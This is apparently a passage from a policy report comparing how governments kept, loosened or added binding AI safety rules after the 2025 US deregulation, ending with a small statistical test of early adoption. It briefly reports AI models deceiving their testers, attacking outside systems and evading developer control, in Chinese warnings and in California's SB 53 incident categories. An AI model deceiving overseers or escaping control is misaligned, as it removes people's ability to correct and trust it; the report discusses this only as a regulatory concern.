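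American policy also did not determine when China acted. In 2025, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* described the regulator as cautious about new binding rules after its burst of activity on generative AI, and as relying on TC260's guidance instead. The labelling measures were an exception, but officials had drafted them before Trump took office. New binding rules on AI companions and research ethics followed in April 2026, while the US government was still urging deregulation. If China had been following American policy, it would more likely have loosened its rules in that period.

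Party control and social stability are central to the different-purpose view. These aims explain the filing system and the labeling rules well, and they partly explain the rules on AI companions. They don't explain the recent warnings about models that deceive their testers or attack outside systems, which suggest that Chinese officials are responding to the same incidents as officials in Brussels and Washington.

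TC260 could turn some of those warnings into duties before parliament agrees on a law. Regulators issued a mandatory technical standard alongside the labelling measures. In March 2026 the committee set up a working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At the group's first meeting, Zhou asked members to anticipate frontier risks. Its priorities for the year include standards for agents and safeguards. A mandatory standard requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release would be China's first clear frontier safety rule.

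## Governments that loosened, waited or added rules elsewhere

Apart from the EU, South Korea and China, governments responded to American deregulation in different ways. The United Kingdom and Canada had planned binding rules but passed none. Japan passed a law without penalties. Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Italy added binding laws that mainly regulate how people use AI and put no separate duties on frontier developers. The clearest new duties on frontier developers after January 2025 came from American states, whose AI laws the Trump administration tried to stop.

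### The United Kingdom's missing bill

The Labour Party won the British election of July 2024 with a manifesto that promised binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government repeated the promise that month in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's programme, but never published a bill. Unlike the United States, Britain therefore gave up its rule before it took effect.

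In February 2025 Labour sources told the Guardian that ministers had delayed Britain's AI bill to stay in step with the Trump administration. That month Britain and the United States both declined to sign the closing declaration of the Paris AI summit, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

But ministers had meant to publish the bill before Christmas 2024, so it was already late when Trump took office. They also had their own reasons to hesitate. Ball (2026) recalls in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that Prime Minister Keir Starmer repeatedly said economic growth would depend partly on AI. By the summer of 2025 ministers wanted a broader bill that would also cover AI companies' use of copyrighted work, which delayed it further.

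Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and spread responsibility for technology policy across government in his first week. This may have made it harder to agree on a bill, though it cannot explain why there was none in the previous two years. In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to decide how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

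Ministers did seek narrower powers. In September they were considering ways to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security, according to Howse (2026) in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*. In October the government proposed a late amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly concerns essential services such as energy. Smith (2026) explains in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that if an energy company or data centre used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever it was based. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems, order it to run its own tests and impose sanctions if it refused.

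That would be a binding power over frontier developers, with no compute threshold that could exclude a capable model. But ministers would decide whether to use it, whereas the EU's Article 55 duties apply without such a decision.

Smith opposes the amendment, partly because Parliament had so little time to examine it and partly because Britain depends on foreign models. She cites a finding by the Centre for the Governance of AI that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. These figures support her case less than they appear to, because Britain had no frontier AI law, so other rules or commercial choices must explain its 7%. Even if the AI Act caused the whole difference between Britain and the EU, it would have affected about one release in 25.

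A parliamentary committee reached the opposite conclusion from Smith. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, members of three parties found that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. They listed ten gaps, including:

- no legal power to get access to models
- no independent check on companies' safety claims
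- no mandatory reporting of incidents
- no power to restrict or stop a model's release
- too little protection for whistleblowers

The AI Security Institute relies on developers' cooperation to test models. The committee pointed out that cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release or any action when the Institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. It recommended a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, along with targeted regulation and an international convention. Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to the governing party, so a law had support within that party.

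The British government still did not commit itself to an AI law. According to *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026), Burnham responded to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that probably involved AI tools by setting out four principles, including human control and independent verification, but promised no legislation. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

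Reynolds's fear does not depend on pressure from Washington, because a country that relies on a few foreign companies has to worry about losing their products whoever is president. The US shift probably helped to delay the British bill in early 2025, but by late 2026 dependence on American developers and disagreement within the government were at least as important. Trump's partial return to oversight has not changed the British position.

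### Canada's AI and Data Act

Canada came closer to passing a law. In June 2022 the government introduced Bill C-27, which contained the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) alongside new privacy rules. AIDA would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of high-impact systems, such as those used in hiring or biometric identification. The most serious offences would have carried fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue. In late 2023 the government proposed adding duties for general-purpose systems.

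Bill C-27 stalled long before Trump's return. The Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022), the official record of the bill, shows that the House of Commons approved it in principle in April 2023 by 205 votes to 109. A committee then held 34 meetings on it over a year. According to the AI Safety Gov Tracker, the committee suspended its line-by-line review on 29 May 2024 and decided in November to keep it suspended until at least February 2025.

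On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and every unfinished government bill, including the one containing the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What’s Next After AIDA?* treats this as the cause of AIDA's end. Trump took office two weeks later. His tariff threats had added to the crisis in Trudeau's government, but they had nothing to do with AI. AIDA's lapse was therefore a domestic event and should not count as Canada following the United States.

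Mark Carney won Canada's April 2025 election and appointed the country's first AI minister, Evan Solomon. In June, Solomon said that Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", according to a Canadian Press report carried by the radio station CKOM. He also said that the United States and China "have no desire" to regulate, according to MobileSyrup (2025). He told The Logic (2025) that the government would not reintroduce AIDA as a whole. He said that Canada "can't regulate alone to stifle innovation", but that he did not want a "Wild West" either.

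Solomon was wrong about China, which was already testing chatbots and effectively licensing them. But as Canada's AI minister, he gave American inaction as a reason for his country's caution, which is what we would expect if governments' decisions were correlated. Carney's government also had its own reason to want faster AI adoption, since only 12% of Canadian businesses were using AI to produce goods or services.

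Carney published the resulting strategy on 4 June 2026. The law firm Fasken's *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it contains no new general AI law. In it, the industry department, ISED, promises C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to study risks and evaluate models. ISED also promises a certification scheme for trustworthy products and work with frontier companies on cyber and national security threats. None of these commitments places obligations on developers. The legislation promised in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026) concerns privacy and online safety. The law professor Geist (2026) complained that spending money is the easy part and that the government had put off the hard choices.

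One of those online safety laws, Bill C-34, would still bind AI companies. The government introduced it six days after the strategy, and it would make providers of AI chatbots reduce the risk that their products produce harmful content or behave harmfully. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* lists seven kinds of harmful content, including material that encourages children to hurt themselves, incites violence or promotes terrorism. Providers would also need emergency measures for users in crisis. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) adds that chatbots could not pose as humans. A new commission could audit companies, issue orders and penalise them.

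These would be binding safety duties, similar in purpose to China's rules on AI companions, but they wouldn't cover cyberattacks by AI agents or loss of control. The Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026) shows that the House had not yet begun its first main debate on the bill by that summer. Canada prefers an international answer to the larger dangers. In December 2026 Solomon called for a "global technology stability board", an idea Carney has also promoted, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*.

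### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it was fully in effect by 1 September. The Act sets up a national AI headquarters under the prime minister and requires the government to write a basic plan for AI research and use. Businesses must cooperate with government measures. If someone uses AI in a way that violates people's rights, the government can investigate and then give guidance or advice.

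The Act contains no fines, and officials cannot use it to order a product off the market. It is therefore not a binding rule by the definition used here, even though it is a statute and uses the word "must". Officials may embarrass a company by publishing their findings, and Japanese companies often follow official guidance, but a foreign developer that ignored the advice would face no penalty under the Act.

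Japan had considered stricter rules. In February 2024 a project team in the governing Liberal Democratic Party drafted an outline that would have put duties on designated frontier developers, backed by penalties. The government's expert panel preferred to rely on existing laws and voluntary measures, and said so in a draft report in December 2024, after Trump had won the election but before he took office. The US shift did not cause Japan's light approach, though it made that approach more comfortable. The panel had been working since the summer, before the election, and Japan's main worry was that it lagged behind other rich countries in developing and using AI.

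### Binding laws in Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Italy

Vietnam's National Assembly passed a general AI law on 10 December 2025. It took effect on 1 March 2026, but systems already in use have another year to comply, or 18 months in health care, education and finance. The law sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk according to their use and possible harm. Providers of high-risk systems must assess them before use, manage their risks and keep records. Companies must also deal with and report serious incidents. The law leaves the size of fines to government decrees.

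Kazakhstan's president signed an AI law on 17 November 2025, and it took effect on 18 January 2026. It bans some uses, such as manipulating people's behaviour and scoring citizens on their social conduct. It also requires labels on AI-generated content and makes owners of riskier systems manage the risks. The fines, set in the country's code of administrative offences, are small.

Vietnam and Kazakhstan both adopted laws with binding safety rules while Washington was urging deregulation. Neither law sets a compute threshold or a separate regime for frontier developers. The laws would cover an American or Chinese developer only as the supplier of a product for a particular use, and few such companies would lose much by leaving either market. Vietnam is a one-party state and Kazakhstan's elections are not competitive, so their laws, like China's, are little evidence of whether democracies loosen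 their rules together.

Italy's Law 132 of 2025, known as the first national AI law in the EU, has been in force since 10 October 2025. It names the two agencies that will supervise AI and sets rules for medicine, work, courts and the professions. It requires a parent's consent before children under 14 use AI, and it makes spreading harmful deepfakes a crime punishable by one to five years in prison. Article 3 rules out any new duties on advanced models beyond those in the EU's AI Act, so counting Italy's frontier rules separately from the EU's would count the same decision twice.

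### Brazil's unfinished bill

Brazil's Senate passed Bill 2338 on 10 December 2024, between Trump's election and inauguration. The bill was closer to the European model than any other draft outside Europe. It would require developers of general-purpose systems with systemic risk to test them, document the results and reduce foreseeable dangers. Companies could be fined up to 50 million reais (roughly $9 million) or 2% of their revenue for each violation.

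The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, then had to approve the bill. It set up a special committee in 2025 but ended the year without a vote, for mixed reasons. Two domestic disputes slowed the work: whether AI companies should pay for the copyrighted material they train on, and which agency should regulate them. The United States also put heavy pressure on Brazil that year. In July Trump announced 50% tariffs on Brazilian goods, and his trade officials opened an investigation that covered Brazil's treatment of American digital companies. But he was angry mainly about the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro and court rulings on social media, and the domestic disputes were enough to hold up a complicated bill.

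### American states

While other countries hesitated, three American states passed laws on frontier developers, starting with California. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 but signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large" developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

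A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and must follow it. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack or a serious violent crime without meaningful human oversight
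- evades the control of its developer or user

The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of its risk assessments for models it uses internally. That last duty applies during part of the period before release, when the EU's powers are uncertain. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation.

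Like the EU's Code of Practice, SB 53 leaves each company to decide how much risk is acceptable. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore holds developers to commitments they write themselves. Its compute threshold, like South Korea's, can miss leading models. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine of $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, whereas the EU could fine it up to 3%.

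Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's emergency office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These deadlines apply only to incidents on the law's list, most of which involve death, injury or a catastrophe. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it would probably qualify only under an item on models that deceive their developers to get around controls, and that item excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour.

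New York weakened its RAISE Act before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law by dropping the ban and cutting the fines to $1 million and $3 million. The act is still stricter than California's law in one respect, because it requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the state has opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

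Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Outside checks are voluntary under the EU's Code and the Washington accord, so Illinois has the strictest requirement for them among the laws compared here.

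State laws matter more for frontier safety than the size of a state would suggest, because they apply to American companies at home, including Meta, which refused to sign the EU's Code. But not every state tightened its rules. In August 2025 Colorado postponed its law on high-risk systems from February to June 2026 after businesses complained. The EU did much the same with similar duties a few months later.

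### Federal attempts to block the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that companies could not cope with 50 sets of rules. The moratorium was the industry's main request in Congress, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Many senators wanted to keep state laws that protect children or musicians, or objected to Washington overriding the states at all. It was not a vote for frontier safety, and no state had yet passed a frontier law. Republican leaders tried to put a similar measure into the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again.

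Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The Commerce Department had to list the laws it considered too burdensome, and states with such laws could lose federal broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a statute that would override state AI laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so he needed a court to strike the laws down or Congress to override them.

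The order did not stop the states from legislating. Hochul signed the RAISE Act within about ten days of it, and Illinois passed its law the following year. The threat may have encouraged New York to settle for a weaker text, but Hochul also faced lobbying from technology companies and could copy California's SB 53. California and New York both imposed new duties on frontier AI developers when federal opposition was plain. Illinois is slightly weaker evidence that states will legislate despite such opposition, because Trump had begun to move back towards oversight in June 2026, before its governor signed.

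### The jurisdictions compared

The table lists the main AI law or proposal in each jurisdiction. "Frontier duties" means safety duties aimed at the most capable models.

| Jurisdiction | Adopted | In effect | Frontier duties | Maximum penalty | Change since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | June 2024 | August 2025 for model duties | Yes, above 10^25 operations or by designation | For model developers, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Kept model duties, postponed high-risk duties |
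| South Korea | 26 December 2024 | 22 January 2026 | Yes, from 10^26 operations, with two further criteria | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Deferred most fines until at least January 2027 |
| China (generative AI measures) | July 2023 | August 2023 | None specific to them | Suspension of the service, fines under other laws | Added rules on labels, AI companions and ethics review |
| Japan | 28 May 2025 | 1 September 2025 in full | None | None | New law |
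| Vietnam | 10 December 2025 | 1 March 2026 | None specific to them | Left to decrees | New law |
| Kazakhstan | 17 November 2025 | 18 January 2026 | None specific to them | Small administrative fines | New law |
| Italy | September 2025 | 10 October 2025 | Only the EU's | Five years in prison for harmful deepfakes | New law |
| Brazil | Senate only, 10 December 2024 | Not in effect | Proposed | Proposed: 50 million reais or 2% of revenue | No vote in the lower house in 2025 |
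| United Kingdom | No frontier law | Not in effect | None | None | Delayed a promised bill, proposed narrower powers in October 2026 |
| Canada (AIDA) | Never passed | Not in effect | Proposed for general-purpose systems | Proposed: 5% of global revenue or C$25 million | Lapsed on 6 January 2025, not reintroduced |
| United States, federal (Order 14110) | 30 October 2023 | Revoked | Reporting only, until revocation | None in the order itself | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |
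| California (SB 53) | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Yes, above 10^26 operations | $1 million per violation | New law |
| New York (RAISE Act) | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Yes, for large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | New law, weakened before signature |
| Illinois (SB 315) | July 2026 | Start of 2027, audits from 2028 | Yes, for large developers | Unconfirmed | New law |

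## What distinguished the jurisdictions that diverged

The EU and South Korea kept safety duties on frontier developers that they had adopted before Trump took office. California, New York and Illinois passed new ones afterwards. Eight explanations might account for these decisions, but each fails on at least one important case. Most also explain only one of three things: why a government kept a law, why it passed a new one, or why it enforced an existing one.

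Two bodies of political research help explain the divergence. Research on policy diffusion examines how a rule in one place changes the odds of a similar rule elsewhere. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), a study of the lists that governments publish of their own AI systems, names four channels: learning, competition, coercion and shared norms. It adds that governments may also adopt similar rules because they face similar problems. The second body of research concerns veto players, the actors who must consent to a change in law. George Tsebelis, the political scientist who developed the theory, argued that policy becomes harder to change as veto players become more numerous and their aims move further apart. The same conditions therefore make existing laws harder to repeal or weaken and new ones harder to pass.

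### Early adoption and slow repeal

Early adoption seems to protect a rule only if several actors must agree to remove it. In the EU and South Korea, parliaments adopted AI laws before January 2025, and a law of this kind stays in force unless somebody removes it. Biden's reporting order was also in force before 2025, but Trump was able to end it on his first day because a president can revoke an executive order alone.

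Even then, the protection is partial. Colorado's legislature passed its law on high-risk AI in 2024 and postponed it in 2025. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center lists Colorado, Utah and Texas among the states that have rolled back or narrowed AI legislation. It attributes these changes to Trump's December 2025 order, though Colorado first postponed its law four months earlier.

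The EU has many veto players, and observers expected them to slow any retreat. When the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, Kroet quoted a lawyer who thought members of the European Parliament might be reluctant to change laws they had only recently adopted. Four months later, Parliament approved its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45 (Fudan University, 2026). The original AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption, but the Omnibus entered into force eight months after it was proposed, even though negotiators failed to agree in late April. In *AI Act amendments show limits of EU digital simplification agenda*, Bertuzzi (2026) interpreted that failure as a setback for the whole simplification drive.

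The veto players moved quickly because they mostly wanted the same thing. The Martens Centre's *The Politics of Simplifying an Elephant* (2026) notes that 19 heads of state or government wrote to the president of the European Council in October 2025 to urge simpler legislation. This is consistent with Tsebelis's theory, in which many veto players don't prevent change if they agree. The duties on general-purpose models survived because no EU institution proposed removing them, and slow procedure alone would not have protected them.

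South Korea is a clearer counterexample. Its parliament has one chamber, where the president's party has held the majority since June 2025. That party could have postponed the AI Basic Act within weeks but chose not to. Britain's government also faced few veto players, since it has had a large majority in the House of Commons since July 2024, but it did not publish the AI bill it had promised.

Adopting a law early can also make it easier to attack. Casey and Colonna (2026) argue in *The Digital Omnibus on AI, Legislative Legitimacy and the Dynamics of AI* that the EU reopened the AI Act less than two years after it entered into force because of three races: to regulate AI first, to dominate the technology, and to keep the law up to date as the technology changes. Competition between governments, one of the four diffusion channels, thus pushed Europe first to adopt a law and then to loosen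 it.

### A market too large to leave

One possible explanation is market size, because developers have more reason to obey a government if they would lose many customers by leaving. The EU fits this explanation, but Japan and India do not. Both have larger economies than South Korea but, unlike South Korea, put no binding safety duties on developers. Kazakhstan does not fit either, because it passed a law despite its small market.

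The best evidence on what distinguished these jurisdictions comes from Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They read the laws, guidelines, strategies and bills of 19 countries and the EU, and recorded what was missing as well as what they found. They also scored each jurisdiction on economic weight, computing resources, defence, diplomacy and other strengths. These scores do little to explain which jurisdictions regulate. Japan ranks third and has no binding provision on general-purpose AI. South Korea ranks fourth and is the only country in the sample to have legislated, on its own initiative, a linked set of binding provisions comprising a definition, a compute threshold, and duties to assess and test. Brazil ranks twelfth and has more binding provisions than any jurisdiction except the EU, although they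 concern courts, elections and crime.

Market size may still explain what developers do once a law exists. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether the AI Act changes much outside the EU. One side says it changes little, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and write the EU's paperwork only for European customers. The other side says that the Code of Practice applies its safety measures to the model itself, and that building a separate European version would cost more than following the Code worldwide. The second argument is more convincing for frontier safety, because a company that tests whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, or protects the model's weights from theft, does the work once for all its markets.

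There is little direct evidence either way. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found little sign of the AI Act in developers' privacy documents, and Mistral was the only company to refer to it explicitly. But the study appeared nine months before the Commission could issue fines, and privacy policies are unlikely to contain evidence of safety testing.

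Haggard and McKinney (2026), both former American diplomats, argue in *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia* that South Korea has influence beyond its market because Korean firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory that frontier training needs. They also write that Seoul's rules apply in practice to every frontier developer, since all of them serve Korean users. This is true of the labelling duties but not of the duty on high-performance AI, which covers a few models at most. Control over memory chips would matter for safety only if South Korea used it to make developers comply, and it has not.

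### Few domestic developers to protect

Schwab and colleagues chose twenty jurisdictions where, by published estimates, no local developer had trained a model above 10^26 operations. Only two of them, the EU and South Korea, have binding economy-wide duties in force on providers. The lack of a local frontier developer plausibly made it easier for Europe to regulate, since the rules would cost its own companies little, but it cannot explain why these two differ from the other eighteen, which also lack one.

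Countries with weaker AI industries may be drafting more ambitious rules. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have written the most demanding bills in the sample, while several countries with stronger AI industries rely on voluntary measures. None of the four bills has passed, and Schwab and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether drafts become less ambitious as a country's AI industry grows.

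South Korea fits this explanation poorly because it is paying for its own large models. California fits even less well, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there. China does fit it for frontier models. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the association that China launched in February 2025 as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The association represents China abroad without imposing binding requirements that might hold back Chinese developers.

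Domestic AI developers may affect how severe a law is more than whether it exists. The EU has few developers and allows much larger fines than California, which has most of the American developers, or South Korea, which hopes to have some of its own. These three cases are consistent with this explanation but too few to establish it.

### A change of government

The US federal government dropped its rules because a new president wanted to. A change of government explains few of the other outcomes. In Canada, the Liberals stayed in office, but their new prime minister did not revive the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). British voters elected a party that had promised binding rules, but it produced none. South Korea changed presidents and kept its law. In California, the same governor vetoed a strict bill in 2024 and signed a milder one in 2025.

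The British and Canadian cases suggest that a governing party's view of what AI is for matters more than elections do. Ministers in both countries came to see AI mainly as a source of growth, though no election had forced the change.

### Public opinion

The most relevant survey suggests that voters did not drive the divergence, because support for regulation was strongest in the United Kingdom, which has no binding AI law. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports a spring 2024 poll in 11 countries. A majority in every country supported an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. Support was above 80% in the United Kingdom and about 60% in South Korea and Italy, which both have binding laws.

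The poll is old, but opinion seems to have changed little since. Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), the local edition of a 32-country survey, finds that attitudes to AI have barely moved since a jump between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared. Opinion that stayed roughly constant cannot easily explain why the United States reversed its policy in 2025 and South Korea did not.

Other surveys from 2026 found mixed feelings about AI almost everywhere. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings in 34 of 37 countries. Yet *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that a Pew survey, also of 37 countries, found pessimism about jobs and inequality. People can like using AI and still fear for their jobs, so a government cannot tell from either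 result whether voters want duties on frontier developers.

Trust in regulators does not correspond to the strictness of AI laws either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), using surveys from 2025, found that an average of 54% of people trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. Singapore had the highest figure, 81%, but relies mainly on voluntary tools. The United States had the lowest, 31%. The US government deregulated even though more Americans expected federal regulation not to go far enough (41%) than expected it to go too far (27%).

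Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that a median of 53% across 25 countries trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Such support makes an existing law easier to defend in public, but it did not prevent the Omnibus.

Voters may also care about different rules from the ones that survived. Sacchi and Buzzelli found that demand for strict regulation of AI at work was highest when companies cut jobs without making extra profit, and fell sharply when they also created new jobs. In 2026 the EU postponed its duties on hiring software, which relate more directly to voters' worries about work, and kept the duties on frontier models. If public opinion had decided the outcome, legislators would more likely have done the opposite.

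### Dependence on the United States

A country that relies on American trade and protection has reason to avoid annoying Washington. Among the major cases, China depends least on the United States and added rules throughout, while Britain, which depends on it heavily, delayed its AI bill.

South Korea and Japan make the best comparison because they are otherwise so similar. Both are rich Asian democracies that have large chip industries, host tens of thousands of American troops, and sell heavily to the United States. South Korea passed a binding AI law, while Japan passed one that promotes AI and has no penalties. Both countries depend on the United States, so that dependence cannot explain why their laws differ.

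Japan and South Korea differ less in practice than in law. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey", partly because compliance affects who wins government contracts. This pressure is weaker on foreign developers. South Korea has put off most of its fines.

The EU also depends on the United States for defence, which some analysts think explains the Omnibus. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, says the EU adopted the package under pressure from the American government and American technology companies. But the Omnibus did not change the duties that Washington had opposed in writing.

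### One-party control

An authoritarian government can make rules without worrying about elections or hostile lobbying. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) groups China with jurisdictions where the state has strong control and private companies serve its aims, and describes China's AI policy as consistent since 2017. Vietnam's AI law also fits this explanation.

The United Arab Emirates is not a democracy, yet Schwab and colleagues found plenty of guidance there but only two binding provisions, both in the data-protection rules of a financial free zone in Dubai. In China, one-party rule does not mean that a single body decides AI policy. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* lists at least seven Chinese ministries and agencies with a stake in frontier AI, and finds that none of them has clear authority to evaluate its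 risks. One-party control helps to explain how Beijing could regulate chatbots so quickly, but it does not explain which dangers Beijing chose to regulate.

### A small count

Early adoption fits these comparisons better than most of the other explanations, so it deserves a more formal test. To avoid a sample chosen for its results, the test can use the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, with three removed. France and Germany take their binding duties from the EU, so including them would count one decision three times. The United Arab Emirates is excluded because the claim concerns democracies. That leaves 17: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, the EU, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Singapore's status as a democracy is debatable, but dropping it would hardly change the result.

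The other coding choices are:

- A jurisdiction has an early law if its legislature gave final approval before 1 January 2025 to a law with economy-wide safety duties on AI providers.
- It has duties in force if those duties legally applied in December 2026, even if the authorities had deferred the fines. The mapping ends on 30 July 2026, and the count assumes that none of the other 15 has brought such duties into force since.
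- Laws for a single sector, such as Australia's online safety standard, do not count.

Under this coding, the EU and South Korea have both an early law and duties in force, and the other 15 jurisdictions have neither. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a table at least this lopsided. If two of the 17 jurisdictions received duties at random, all 17 × 16 / 2 = 136 possible pairs would be equally likely, and only one of them is the EU and South Korea. The p-value is therefore 1/136, or about 0.007, which researchers would normally call strong evidence of an association.

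This result is fragile. The South Korean parliament passed its law on 26 December 2024, but the acting president promulgated it on 21 January 2025. If adoption is dated from promulgation, South Korea becomes a late adopter and the p-value rises to 2/17, or 0.12. The table shows this and other recodings.

| Coding | Early law, duties in force | Early law, no duties | No early law, duties in force | No early law, no duties | p-value |
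|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 2 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0.007 |
| South Korea dated by promulgation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 15 | 0.12 |
| South Korea's duties not in force until the ministry enforces them | 1 | 1 | 0 | 15 | 0.12 |
| EU and South Korea treated as one decision | 1 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0.06 |
| South Korea dated by promulgation, California added | 1 | 0 | 2 | 15 | 0.17 |
| Only jurisdictions with a law or serious bill around January 2025 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.07 |
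| The same six, South Korea dated by promulgation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.33 |
| Main version plus California, New York and Illinois, December 2026 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 17 | 0.016 |
| The same twenty, January 2027 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 15 | 0.053 |

The six jurisdictions with a law or serious bill are the EU, South Korea, Brazil, Canada, Chile and the United Kingdom. Canada barely qualifies, because its bill lapsed in the first week of January 2025. This smaller group is the fairer sample, because a country that never considered a safety law provides no evidence about whether governments abandon them. The main result looks strong mostly because it includes countries such as Peru and South Africa, which were never likely to have duties in force by now.

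The last two rows show that the p-value depends heavily on the date chosen. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect at the start of 2027, so within a month the p-value will more than triple without any government making a new decision.

The test also favours jurisdictions that adopted laws early. A legislature that began work in January 2025 had less than two years to draft a law, pass it and bring it into force, and the EU took more than three years to adopt its own. California, Vietnam and Kazakhstan show that legislatures can move faster, but part of the association between early laws and present duties exists only because legislation takes time.

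### One American shift and many linked cases

A count of this kind cannot measure how closely other governments' decisions correlate with American ones, because that requires comparing what they do when the United States loosens its rules with what they do when it does not. There has been only one American shift since January 2025, and every other government has responded to it. If four of the six governments with a law or serious bill loosened or stalled, the correlation would be strong if only one of the six would have done so under a different American president, and absent if four would have done so anyway. The events of 2025 and 2026 are consistent with both possibilities.

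The years before 2025 don't show whether the United States and other jurisdictions influence each other's AI rules. In 2023 and 2024 the United States was adding requirements while Europe, South Korea, Canada and Brazil were working on laws, but they may all have been reacting to the recent release of ChatGPT rather than to one another.

The governments also influence one another, so the 17 jurisdictions are not 17 independent pieces of evidence. South Korean legislators drew on the EU's law and later cited Europe's delays as a reason for their own. Haggard and McKinney note that South Korea's decrees match California's law on some points. Switzerland is counted as having no duties, but an expert reviewer told Schwab and colleagues that it has so few rules of its own because it relies on the AI Act's reach beyond the EU's borders.

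European officials are also watching American politics closely. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push for a global AI agreement after the November midterms, hoping that a weakened Trump would make one easier to reach. If the report is right, American elections can influence European decisions even when those decisions go against Washington.

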